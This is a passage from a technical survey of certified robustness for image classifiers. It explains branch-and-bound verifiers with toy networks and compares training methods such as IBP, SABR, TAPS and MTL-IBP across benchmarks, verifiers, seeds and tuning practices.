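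Every split can double the number of open cases. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, so if only 1% are unstable, there are 2²³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, too many for any verifier to check. Branch and bound finishes only when the bounds are good enough to close most cases after a few splits. Otherwise it times out, and the image counts as uncertified.

### Splitting toy network A

Toy network A has the logit difference d = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2.5, where both inputs range over [−1, 1]. Its true maximum is −0.5, but the interval bound is 1.5. Linear bounds do better. Both ReLUs have an input s in [−2, 2], and over that range ReLU(s) is never above the line ½s + 1. Inserting this line for both ReLUs gives

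d ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1 − 2.5 = x₁ − 0.5,

which is at most 0.5. That is still positive, so the verifier has to split.

Suppose the verifier splits the first ReLU. If this ReLU is off, it contributes nothing, and d is at most ½(x₁ − x₂) − 1.5. This bound never exceeds −0.5, so this case needs no further splitting. If the ReLU is on, it contributes exactly x₁ + x₂, and the bound becomes 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.5. This can still reach 0.5, so the verifier then splits the second ReLU within this case.

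| Case | Interval bound on d | Linear bound on d |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| First ReLU off | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First ReLU on | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| First on, second off | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both on | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The verifier completes the proof after two splits and five bound computations if it uses linear bounds, but it never succeeds with plain intervals, however many ReLUs it splits. Even when both ReLUs are on and d equals 2x₁ − 2.5, interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and allows both to equal 2. Branch and bound therefore needs fewer splits with tighter bounds, though each bound takes longer to compute.

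### α,β-CROWN, OVAL and MN-BaB

CROWN is a method for computing linear bounds like those above. It starts from the logit difference and works back through the layers to the input. The verifier α,β-CROWN adds two sets of adjustable numbers and tunes them to make the bound as tight as possible. (This α has nothing to do with the α in the training losses.) A network with one input x in [−1, 1] is enough to show both. Call it toy network D:

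d = x − 2 · ReLU(x) − 0.5

The true maximum of d is −0.5, at x = 0. Because the ReLU has a negative weight, an upper bound on d needs a lower bound on the ReLU. Any line a·x with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 lies on or below the ReLU, which gives d ≤ (1 − 2a)x − 0.5. A slope of ½ gives an upper bound of −0.5, which proves robustness without splitting, whereas a slope of 0 or 1 gives 0.5, which is inconclusive. The α in the verifier's name stands for these slopes.

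The verifier uses the β values to include the constraints from splits in its bounds. Suppose the slope had stayed at 0 and the verifier had split the ReLU. In the "off" case, d = x − 0.5, which reaches 0.5 over the whole box. But this case covers only x ≤ 0, where −βx is never negative for β ≥ 0. So x − 0.5 − βx is also a valid upper bound on d, and with β = 1 it equals −0.5 everywhere. In this example, the verifier could instead have halved the input range. In a deep network, however, the split restricts a hidden neuron, and there is no simple way to turn that restriction into a smaller input box.

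De Palma and colleagues use α,β-CROWN only for the bounds. They do the splitting in a framework called OVAL and choose the next ReLU to split with a rule adapted from their work on IBP-R. A good rule picks the ReLUs whose approximation loosens the bounds most, which can greatly reduce the number of cases.

MN-BaB, the verifier in the SABR and TAPS papers, combines branch and bound with multi-neuron constraints, which each constrain several neurons at once. On toy network A, the two hidden neurons satisfy z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2 for every input in the box, though separate bounds on z₁ and z₂ don't imply this. Adding the constraint proves d ≤ −0.5 without any splits. To save time, Mao and colleagues first try plain intervals and CROWN-IBP, and run MN-BaB only on images that neither can certify.

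### Certified accuracy depends on the verifier

Müller and colleagues measured how the verifier affects SABR's results. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ, the relative size of SABR's small box, ranging from 0.0125 to 1. They then certified the first 1,000 test images with three verifiers: intervals (which they call Box), the linear bounds of DeepPoly, and MN-BaB. At λ = 1, which is IBP training, the choice of verifier made little difference. As λ decreased, natural and adversarial accuracy rose, but the three certified accuracies moved apart:

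- With intervals, certified accuracy fell quickly.
- With DeepPoly, it fell more slowly but never benefited from the smaller boxes.
- With MN-BaB, it first rose and then fell, once the networks had become too hard even for branch and bound.

Intervals do badly on SABR-trained networks, even though SABR trains with intervals, because training keeps them narrow only for a small box and certification has to start from the full one. At λ = 0.0125, the full box is 80 times as wide as the box used in training. Müller and colleagues suspect that the more accurate networks rely on interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures. They saw the same pattern at both usual radii, and it was stronger in a narrower network, which is easier to over-regularize.

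De Palma and colleagues found that interval-certified accuracy generally rises with the weight α in CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP, except for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Accuracy certified with branch and bound can rise and then fall as α increases.

The clearest numbers come from the TAPS paper, in which Mao and colleagues certified each network with both intervals and MN-BaB. The table compares IBP training with the TAPS split that had the highest certified accuracy under MN-BaB.

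| Benchmark | IBP training, intervals | IBP training, MN-BaB | TAPS, intervals | TAPS, MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.83% | 98.13% | 62.83% | 98.39% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.08% | 93.15% | 92.76% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.54% | 56.14% | 24.36% | 61.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.26% | 34.60% | 32.92% | 35.10% |

IBP training has higher certified accuracy than every TAPS split on all four benchmarks when intervals are the verifier, so the advantage of TAPS depends entirely on a more precise verifier. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a TAPS network trained with four ReLU layers under attack had a certified accuracy of 98.03% with MN-BaB and 4.75% with intervals.

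This also makes older comparisons between training methods unreliable, because researchers often certified the older networks with weaker verifiers. Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on a published CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 54.0% in the original paper, even though the published network was slightly less accurate on clean images than the paper reported. This four-point gain from the verifier alone is as large as many gains that papers attribute to new training methods.

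### Where the time goes

The TAPS experiments on MNIST at ε = 0.3 also show how quickly certification time can grow. Mao and colleagues increased the weight of the TAPS gradient relative to the IBP gradient and recorded the average certification time per image. The last column gives the share of images for which the verifier found neither a proof nor an adversarial example, calculated as adversarial accuracy minus certified accuracy.

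| Training | Seconds per image | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 2.3 | 93.15% | 0.22% |
| TAPS weight 1 | 4.5 | 93.36% | 0.44% |
| TAPS weight 5 | 6.9 | 93.62% | 0.39% |
| TAPS weight 10 | 15.7 | 93.02% | 1.41% |
| TAPS weight 15 (partial test set) | 42.8 | 91.55% | 3.45% |
| TAPS weight 20 (partial test set) | 73.7 | 82.67% | 11.66% |
| TAPS loss alone (partial test set) | 817.1 | 17.50% | 77.00% |

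Verifying the network trained on the TAPS loss alone takes 817 seconds per image, so only about 210 images fit within the two-day limit, and the 17.50% result is a rough estimate.

Most of the certification time goes to images that the verifier never decides. MN-BaB had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If 77% of the images use up the full limit, they account for 770 of the 817 seconds in the average. For the IBP network, 0.22% of the images at 1,000 seconds each account for 2.2 of the 2.3 seconds. This calculation fits most rows well, but it gives too much time for a weight of 20 and too little for a weight of 5. The average time therefore mainly reflects how many images time out.

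Certifying a whole test set can easily take longer than training the network. These are the times for a single graphics card in the TAPS paper:

| Network | Training | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| TAPS, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39 hours | 46 hours |
| STAPS, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 13 hours | 111 hours |
| TAPS, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| STAPS, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14 hours | 22 hours |
| TAPS, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 85 hours | 6.5 hours |
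| STAPS, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 239 hours | 10 hours |

At 2/255, STAPS takes 26 fewer hours to train than TAPS but 65 more hours to certify. Training and certification together therefore take 39 hours longer, although the STAPS network is more accurate. TinyImageNet is quick to certify because these networks misclassify more than 70% of the images, and misclassified images need no proof.

### The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy

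In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues tuned all the methods with the same care and certified the networks with MN-BaB. They measured adversarial accuracy with a combination of PGD and MN-BaB's own search for adversarial examples. The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is therefore again the share of undecided images. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with two estimates of the share of unstable ReLUs.

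| Method | Certified | Adversarial | Gap | Unstable ReLUs, sampled | Unstable ReLUs, interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% | 0.11 | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 57.28% | 0.17 | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 62.62% | 1.35 | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 66.09% | 1.88 | 1.32% | 2.64% |
| SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 1.95 | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 3.28 | 1.53% | 3.42% |

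The verifier leaves 11 of the 10,000 test images undecided for IBP and 328 for MTL-IBP. At 1,000 seconds each, these undecided images take 3 hours of computation for IBP and almost 4 days for MTL-IBP.

The sampled estimate of unstable ReLUs counts those that switch when the network is run on 50 random perturbations of each image. It can miss some, so it is a lower limit. The interval estimate is an upper limit, because intervals may contain zero even when the ReLU never switches. The two limits are close for IBP, but for MTL-IBP the upper limit is more than twice the lower one, so up to half of the ReLUs counted as unstable by interval arithmetic may be stable. A verifier with tighter bounds can prove that many of these are stable and avoid splitting them. The number of unstable ReLUs explains the gap fairly well but not completely. CROWN-IBP and TAPS have almost the same share of unstable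 ReLUs by interval bounds, yet the gap for TAPS is eight times as large.

The gap is much smaller on the other benchmarks. MTL-IBP's gap on TinyImageNet is 0.8 points. At 8/255, no certified training method in *CTBENCH* has a gap of more than 0.8 points, probably because the successful methods put much more weight on interval bounds.

Networks trained with less emphasis on intervals have larger gaps. Müller and colleagues ran MN-BaB on the published COLT networks, which were trained on attacks inside zonotopes. The gap was 5.2 points at 2/255 and 4.2 points at 8/255.

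Networks trained only against attacks are very hard to certify. *CTBENCH* reports a certified accuracy of about zero for its PGD network at a perturbation size of 2/255, because the verifier failed on all of the first ten test images. Ten images is a small sample, since a verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about 6% of the time. But the verifier also failed on all ten images for both adversarial training methods on all five benchmarks, which makes ten networks and a hundred failed attempts. The true figure may not be exactly zero, but it is surely very low. Nobody is likely to measure it precisely with this verifier, since 10,000 images at 1,000 seconds each would take 116 days.

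### Where cheaper verifiers are enough

The case for complete verifiers is weaker on the larger datasets. De Palma and colleagues found that CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP beat all earlier certified accuracies on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 even without one. The earlier records were 22.16% for STAPS on TinyImageNet and 9.54% on ImageNet64 for SortNet, an architecture robust by construction. With complete verification by branch and bound, CC-IBP reached 26.39% and 11.87%, so branch and bound added at most 4.2 points on TinyImageNet and 2.3 on ImageNet64.

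This is strong evidence that mixed losses do more than shift work from training to verification. The networks are better even with a weak verifier, at least on these datasets. However, results with the retuned SABR showed that part of the improvement comes from careful tuning, and the amount of computation branch and bound requires still limited the choice of α on ImageNet64.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, interval bounds give nearly the same certified accuracy as branch and bound. For MTL-IBP at α = 0.5, certified accuracy was 34.6% with intervals and 35.44% with branch and bound. The IBP network of Shi and colleagues had 34.97% with intervals, so someone who can only use interval bounds loses about 0.4 points of certified accuracy by choosing MTL-IBP and gains 4.4 points of natural accuracy. Branch and bound is needed most at 2/255, where mixed losses also improve certified accuracy the most.

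### Certifying new inputs in use

Whatever the training method, the finished network classifies an image in one forward pass. Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so someone who only wants to know how robust the network is on average can run the verifier once on that set. But the proofs cover only the test images and the allowed perturbations of them, so the verifier has to run again if a user wants a certificate for a new image.

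For a new image, which has no label, the verifier can prove that the prediction is the same everywhere in the box around the image, but not that it is correct. If an attacker has changed each pixel by at most ε, the original image also lies in that box, so a proof shows that the network would have given the original the same label. However, the box around a manipulated image can extend up to 2ε from the original, further than the test-set proofs reach, so the attacker may well be able to prevent a proof even without changing the label.

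Interval bounds take very little extra computation. At 2/255, they can almost immediately certify an IBP-trained network's predictions on about 54% of images like those in the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 24% for the best TAPS network and 0% for the CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP networks. If certificates are needed within milliseconds, plain IBP is the better choice at this radius, despite its lower certified accuracy under MN-BaB.

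If the user can wait, the average times from testing give a rough idea of the capacity needed. STAPS at 2/255 took about 40 seconds per test image, so one graphics card could handle about 2,200 images a day. The real number would probably be lower, because in a test the verifier can skip images that the network misclassifies, but in use nobody knows which those are. Waiting times would also vary widely, with many certificates arriving quickly and some images reaching the time limit.

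If the verifier times out, the user doesn't learn whether the image is safe, and the system needs another way to proceed, such as asking a person or accepting the prediction without a proof. Finding an adversarial example is no more helpful. For CC-IBP at 2/255, about one in five correct predictions would have no certificate for one of these two reasons, since natural accuracy is 80.09% and certified accuracy is 63.78%.

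### What better verifiers could change

De Palma and colleagues note that the first verifiers could only handle networks with hundreds of neurons, whereas later ones could handle VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier. The accuracies and times above come from verifiers published by 2022, and *CTBENCH*, from 2025, still uses MN-BaB. A newer verifier might certify the same networks faster.

A stronger verifier could not raise these networks' certified accuracy by much, because certified accuracy cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, whichever verifier is used. In *CTBENCH* at 2/255, the gain could be at most 3.28 points for the MTL-IBP network and 0.11 points for the IBP network.

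The larger effect of a faster verifier would be on training. It would make smaller values of α and λ practical, which would produce networks that are more accurate on clean images. A verifier that could handle PGD-trained networks could raise their certified accuracy by up to 72 points at 2/255, leaving little reason to train with interval bounds at that radius. This would take much more than a modest speed-up, because PGD-trained networks have many more ReLUs that the verifier may have to split.

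## How much mixed losses improve certified accuracy under fair comparison

Certification is slow, so papers on certified training usually copy older methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. Those scores may come from a weaker verifier, a shorter time limit or poorly chosen settings, which would make the new method look better than it is. Two groups have rerun the main methods under common conditions. In both studies, the best mixed loss raised certified accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points over IBP training at small perturbation radii, but hardly at all at large ones.

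### What CTBENCH changed

For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues implemented six methods in one code library, trained CNN7 with each, and certified all the networks with MN-BaB at 1,000 seconds per image. They also fixed two mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalization.

One mistake affected batches too large for the graphics card's memory. The code processed such a batch in parts and computed a separate mean and spread for each part, so these statistics were as noisy as those of a much smaller batch. The new library uses statistics from the full batch. The other mistake was to change the statistics between the attack and the loss, as the original SABR code did. The clean loss and the robust loss then belonged to slightly different networks, so it made little sense to add them. With one set of statistics per batch, it is possible to train on

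(1 − w) · (clean loss) + w · (robust loss).

Mao and colleagues tried values of w from 0.7 to 1 and were surprised that values below 1 could improve both accuracies considerably at small radii.

Each method was tuned by grid search, which means trying combinations from a fixed list of values, here for w, the ℓ1 penalty and some of the method's own parameters. The effects of the tuning and the corrections can't be fully separated, because w only became tunable after the corrections. But in one case, IBP training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, nearly all of the improvement came from tuning. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%, the same settings in the new library gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

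The verifier matters more for IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The published certified accuracy of 52.85% came from interval bounds. The newly trained network reached 54.22% with interval bounds and 55.99% with MN-BaB, so better training added 1.4 percentage points and the better verifier added 1.8. The choice between modern complete verifiers hardly matters. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL on CIFAR-10, their results differed on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255.

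### The results beside the published scores

| Benchmark | Method | Natural, published | Natural, CTBENCH | Certified, published | Certified, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.84% | 98.87% | 97.95% | 98.26% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.83% | 98.94% | 97.76% | 98.21% |
| | SABR | 99.23% | 99.08% | 98.22% | 98.40% |
| | TAPS | 99.19% | 99.16% | 98.39% | 98.52% |
| | STAPS | 99.15% | 99.11% | 98.37% | 98.47% |
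| | MTL-IBP | 99.25% | 99.18% | 98.38% | 98.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.67% | 98.54% | 93.10% | 93.80% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 98.18% | 98.48% | 92.98% | 93.90% |
| | SABR | 98.75% | 98.66% | 93.40% | 93.68% |
| | TAPS | 97.94% | 98.56% | 93.62% | 93.95% |
| | STAPS | 98.53% | 98.74% | 93.51% | 93.64% |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.80% | 98.74% | 93.62% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% | 67.49% | 52.85% | 55.99% |
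| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 67.60% | 53.97% | 57.11% |
| | SABR | 79.24% | 77.86% | 62.84% | 63.61% |
| | TAPS | 75.09% | 74.44% | 61.56% | 61.27% |
| | STAPS | 79.76% | 77.05% | 62.98% | 64.21% |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 78.82% | 63.24% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% | 48.51% | 34.97% | 35.28% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% | 48.25% | 33.38% | 32.59% |
| | SABR | 52.38% | 52.71% | 35.13% | 35.34% |
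| | TAPS | 49.76% | 49.96% | 35.10% | 35.25% |
| | STAPS | 52.82% | 51.49% | 34.65% | 35.11% |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35% | 54.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92% | 26.77% | 17.87% | 19.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62% | 28.44% | 17.93% | 22.14% |
| | SABR | 28.85% | 30.58% | 20.46% | 20.96% |
| | TAPS | 28.34% | 28.64% | 20.82% | 21.58% |
| | STAPS | 28.98% | 30.63% | 22.16% | 22.31% |
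| | MTL-IBP | 37.56% | 35.97% | 26.09% | 27.73% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP has 8.4 points more certified accuracy and 11.3 points more natural accuracy than IBP training. In the published scores, the certified gain was 10.4 points, so about a fifth of that gain came from a weak baseline. The gain requires a complete verifier. With CROWN-IBP bounds instead, the same IBP network has a certified accuracy of 54.57%, SABR has 44.79% and MTL-IBP has only 23.31%.

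At 8/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 0.13 points above IBP's, a difference of 13 test images. Its natural accuracy is 5.8 points higher, but training took about twice as long and certification three times as long. On MNIST, the best mixed loss gains 0.26 points at ε = 0.1 and 0.15 points at ε = 0.3, compared with 0.44 and 0.52 in the published scores.

The difference between radii fits the over-regularization argument. Mao and colleagues compared certified accuracy with propagation tightness, which is close to 1 when interval bounds are nearly exact. At the smaller radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with looser bounds always had higher certified accuracy. At the larger radius there was no clear pattern, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

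The TinyImageNet results are harder to interpret. MTL-IBP leads IBP by 7.9 points, but SABR and TAPS do worse than CROWN-IBP, a sound method. SABR probably scored low because of the tuning grid. Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published size of SABR's small box and tried only larger ones, so λ stayed at 0.4 on this dataset. De Palma and colleagues had already reached 25.85% with λ = 0.01. Most of MTL-IBP's 6.8-point lead over SABR is therefore probably due to tuning rather than to the difference between the two losses.

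The grid was also too narrow for MTL-IBP at 2/255, because its smallest α was 0.01 and De Palma and colleagues had used 0.004. CTBENCH is a much fairer comparison than the published scores, but its methods are not all equally well tuned.

### Why one configuration per method can mislead

Mao and colleagues tuned mainly for certified accuracy and treated any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus. Certified accuracy is higher than the published score in 26 of the 30 rows, but natural accuracy is higher in only 16. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, their network has 1.2 points more certified accuracy than the published one and 1.3 points less natural accuracy. It isn't clear that the method has improved, since the two networks may only reflect different trade-offs between certified and natural accuracy.

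Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole Pareto fronts of natural and certified accuracy. They searched for each front with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to decide which settings to try next:

1. Train networks with ten random combinations of settings and measure both accuracies.
2. Fit a statistical model to each accuracy. The model predicts the result of untried settings and how uncertain that prediction is.
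3. Choose the settings that should enlarge the front most, train a network with them, and update the models.
4. Stop after 100 networks. Repeat the search from two other random seeds and merge the three fronts.

The size of a front is the area it dominates on a plot of the two accuracies. Suppose the front has one network with 80% natural and 60% certified accuracy and another with 70% and 64%. Together they dominate an area of 0.80 · 0.60 + 0.70 · 0.04 = 0.508. A new network with 75% and 63% would increase the area to 0.5095, while one with 70% and 60% would add nothing. The search also used minimum accuracies, such as 60% natural and 40% certified at 2/255, to avoid spending time on extreme trade-offs.

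The search varied far more settings than earlier tuning had, including the optimizer, learning rate, warm-up length, training radius and attack radius. Running a complete verifier on 300 networks per method would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues used interval, CROWN-IBP and CROWN bounds during the search. They ran α,β-CROWN only on selected networks from the resulting fronts.

This shortcut worked well at 8/255, where the bounds and the complete verifier ranked the networks almost identically. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. The search may well have missed MTL-IBP networks that only branch and bound can certify.

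The table gives the two ends of each front, with natural accuracy before certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | End with highest natural accuracy | End with highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26% / 54.29% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49% / 54.13% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 83.10% / 60.03% | 79.90% / 64.49% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54% / 62.82% | 79.10% / 64.61% |
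| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20% / 28.33% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43% / 28.72% | 49.73% / 34.78% |
| | SABR | 59.12% / 28.68% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82% / 32.55% | 51.87% / 35.74% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24% / 20.79% | 31.92% / 21.82% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38% / 20.71% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 42.27% / 23.13% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80% / 30.45% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

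A single configuration can understate how well a method performs, as it did for SABR. In the published scores at 2/255, MTL-IBP beats SABR in both natural and certified accuracy. But SABR's Pareto front includes a network with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, both higher than the published MTL-IBP scores. On TinyImageNet, the search reduced λ to about 0.002, and SABR's certified accuracy rose to 28.86%, almost 8 points above its score in CTBENCH.

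The improvements don't seem to come from different code. Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255 with the published settings and got natural accuracies within half a point of those reported. Their library kept the older treatment of batch normalization for these two methods, so good results don't require the corrections in CTBENCH.

### No method wins everywhere

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR tends to be best at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. At 2/255, the evidence for SABR is convincing. Its network with 81.96% natural accuracy beats MTL-IBP's most naturally accurate network by 0.4 points in natural accuracy and 1.3 points in certified accuracy. But MTL-IBP's lead in highest certified accuracy is only 0.12 points, which is too small to be meaningful.

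On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP leads by 1.8 points in best certified accuracy, and SABR leads by 2.5 points in best natural accuracy. However, the two networks listed for MTL-IBP are almost identical, and both use an α of about 0.001, the lowest value in the search range. A smaller α would probably have extended MTL-IBP's trade-off front towards higher natural accuracy, so some of the difference between the methods may come from the limits of the search.

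At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP produce the networks with the highest natural accuracy, above 60%, but these certify only about 28% of the images. Near the highest certified accuracy, the four methods perform similarly. The search found an IBP network with 52.59% natural and 35.09% certified accuracy, compared with 54.18% and 35.27% for an MTL-IBP network. Better tuning of IBP therefore reduces the natural accuracy gap from 5.8 points in CTBENCH to about 1.6 points.

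Kaulen and colleagues let the search mix the clean loss into IBP and CROWN-IBP, as Gowal and colleagues had done in 2018, so the IBP in this study is not a purely sound method. In the IBP networks at 8/255 with the higher certified accuracies, the clean loss seems to keep about half the weight even after the ramp-up. This assumes that the published settings give the final weight as a fraction of the starting weight, the only reading that fits all the listed values. A loss with this mix is the same as MTL-IBP's, except that it uses the clean image instead of the attacked one. The good IBP results at this radius therefore suggest that the attack adds little there, which agrees with De Palma and colleagues' experiments without an attack, but they are not evidence that a sound loss does just as well.

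The next table gives the largest gain in certified accuracy of any mixed loss that includes an attack over IBP, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Published scores | CTBENCH | Pareto search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 8.85 |

Kaulen and colleagues write that earlier work overstated recent progress, especially at large radii, but that the gains at small radii are larger than people had assumed. SABR's results on TinyImageNet support the second claim, since its certified gain over IBP grows from 2.6 points in the published scores to 7.0. However, the certified gain at 2/255 is smaller than the published scores suggest.

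CROWN-IBP also deserves more credit at 2/255 than it usually gets. The highest certified accuracy on its front is 60.94%, which is 3.7 points below the best mixed loss, compared with a gap of 7.3 points in CTBENCH. But the network that reached 60.94% was also trained with much of the weight on the clean loss.

For MTL-IBP at 2/255, a full search took 237 hours, and verifying the selected networks took another 1,300. Reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut verification to about 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers develop methods for fast verification instead of continually raising time limits to certify a few more images.

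### Variation between training runs

Training with the same settings but a different random seed produces a different network, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. Published scores usually come from the best of three runs. If certified accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across seeds, the best of three runs is on average about 0.25 points above the mean.

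Mao and colleagues trained every method with three seeds. The table gives the mean certified accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.25 ± 0.03 | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 19.87 ± 0.19 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.17 ± 0.05 | 93.84 ± 0.12 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.49 ± 0.18 | 21.69 ± 0.42 |
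| SABR | 98.42 ± 0.03 | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 21.14 ± 0.20 |
| TAPS | 98.50 ± 0.04 | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 21.54 ± 0.22 |
| STAPS | 98.38 ± 0.10 | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 22.03 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.31 ± 0.06 | 93.82 ± 0.21 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.23 ± 0.18 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

The best mixed loss improves on IBP by far more than this variation at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but not at 8/255. There, STAPS has the highest mean, 0.33 points (about one standard deviation) above IBP's, and SABR's mean is slightly below IBP's. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, TAPS and SABR seem better than IBP, but by at most a quarter of a point.

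Most of the published differences between mixed losses are too small to trust. At 2/255, the published scores of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP are 62.84%, 62.98% and 63.24%, and their means in the table are within 0.4 points of each other. Only TAPS scores clearly lower at this radius. At 8/255, the published scores of the four mixed losses span 0.8 points, while SABR's score alone has a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

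The choice of test images adds further uncertainty. At 8/255, five of the six methods in CTBENCH certify about 3,500 images each, but only 2,268 images are certified by all six, and 5,206 are certified by none. These counts imply that two methods disagree on about 1,120 images on average, so the difference between their certified accuracies has a standard error of about 0.33 points from the sampling of test images alone.

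In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and tried to certify 100 test images for each with α,β-CROWN. At ε = 0.007, the mean certified accuracy was 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, although natural accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. On a set of photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao list 11 papers that report no confidence intervals, including those that introduced COLT, CROWN-IBP and SABR. None of these papers reports an improvement above 9.85 points, and Le and Cao conclude that such results are unconvincing.

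That conclusion doesn't carry over to certified training. Le and Cao used ordinary cross-entropy, which did not train their networks to be verifiable. They also measured the largest variation where certified accuracy changes fastest with the radius. Mean certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. At that slope, differences between seeds that shift the curve sideways by only 0.001 are enough to produce a standard deviation of about 30 points. In CTBENCH, where the loss controls the bounds directly, the largest standard deviation is 0.68 points.

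Le and Cao are still right that papers should report the variation. They also split the 100 test images in half to test whether a seed that scores well on one half scores well on the other. On MNIST, the networks' scores on the two halves were almost perfectly correlated, but on the Mars photographs the correlation fell as low as 0.31. Scores on 50 images are noisy, so the true correlation may be higher. Even so, picking the seed with the best test score is a poor way to find a better network.

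### Tuning on the test images

Choosing settings by their test score tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, and the effect grows with the number of settings tried. Both Mao and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images in their main comparisons, as is usual in this field. If 300 settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best would typically score more than 0.8 points above the average.

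Kaulen and colleagues checked for this by repeating their CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse than those tuned on the test images in every case at 2/255 and in almost every case at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well the methods work on new images. Part of the drop may come from training on fewer images, unless the final networks were retrained on the full set.

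The inflation was much smaller when De Palma and colleagues tuned only α on held-out images and then retrained with those images included. At 2/255, the certified accuracies of CC-IBP and MTL-IBP stayed within 0.1 points of their main results. However, they tried only five values of α per method and had chosen the other settings using the test images.

Test-set tuning probably doesn't change the main comparison with IBP. It raises every method's scores, and the 8-point gap is much larger than any plausible difference in how much each method benefits. The small differences at 8/255 are less reliable, because a method with more settings to tune has more chances to score well by luck. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks from their 2/255 fronts with three seeds, some were worse than others in both standard and certified accuracy, so they had been on the front by luck. Kaulen and colleagues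 treat only differences above 0.5 points as meaningful.

### SortNet at 8/255

None of the methods above has the highest reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced SortNet, a network built so that no output can change by more than the largest change in any pixel. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the true class's score can fall, and another class's can rise, by at most ε. The prediction therefore cannot change if the true class leads by more than 2ε, which is about 0.063 at this radius. Checking this lead takes a single forward pass.

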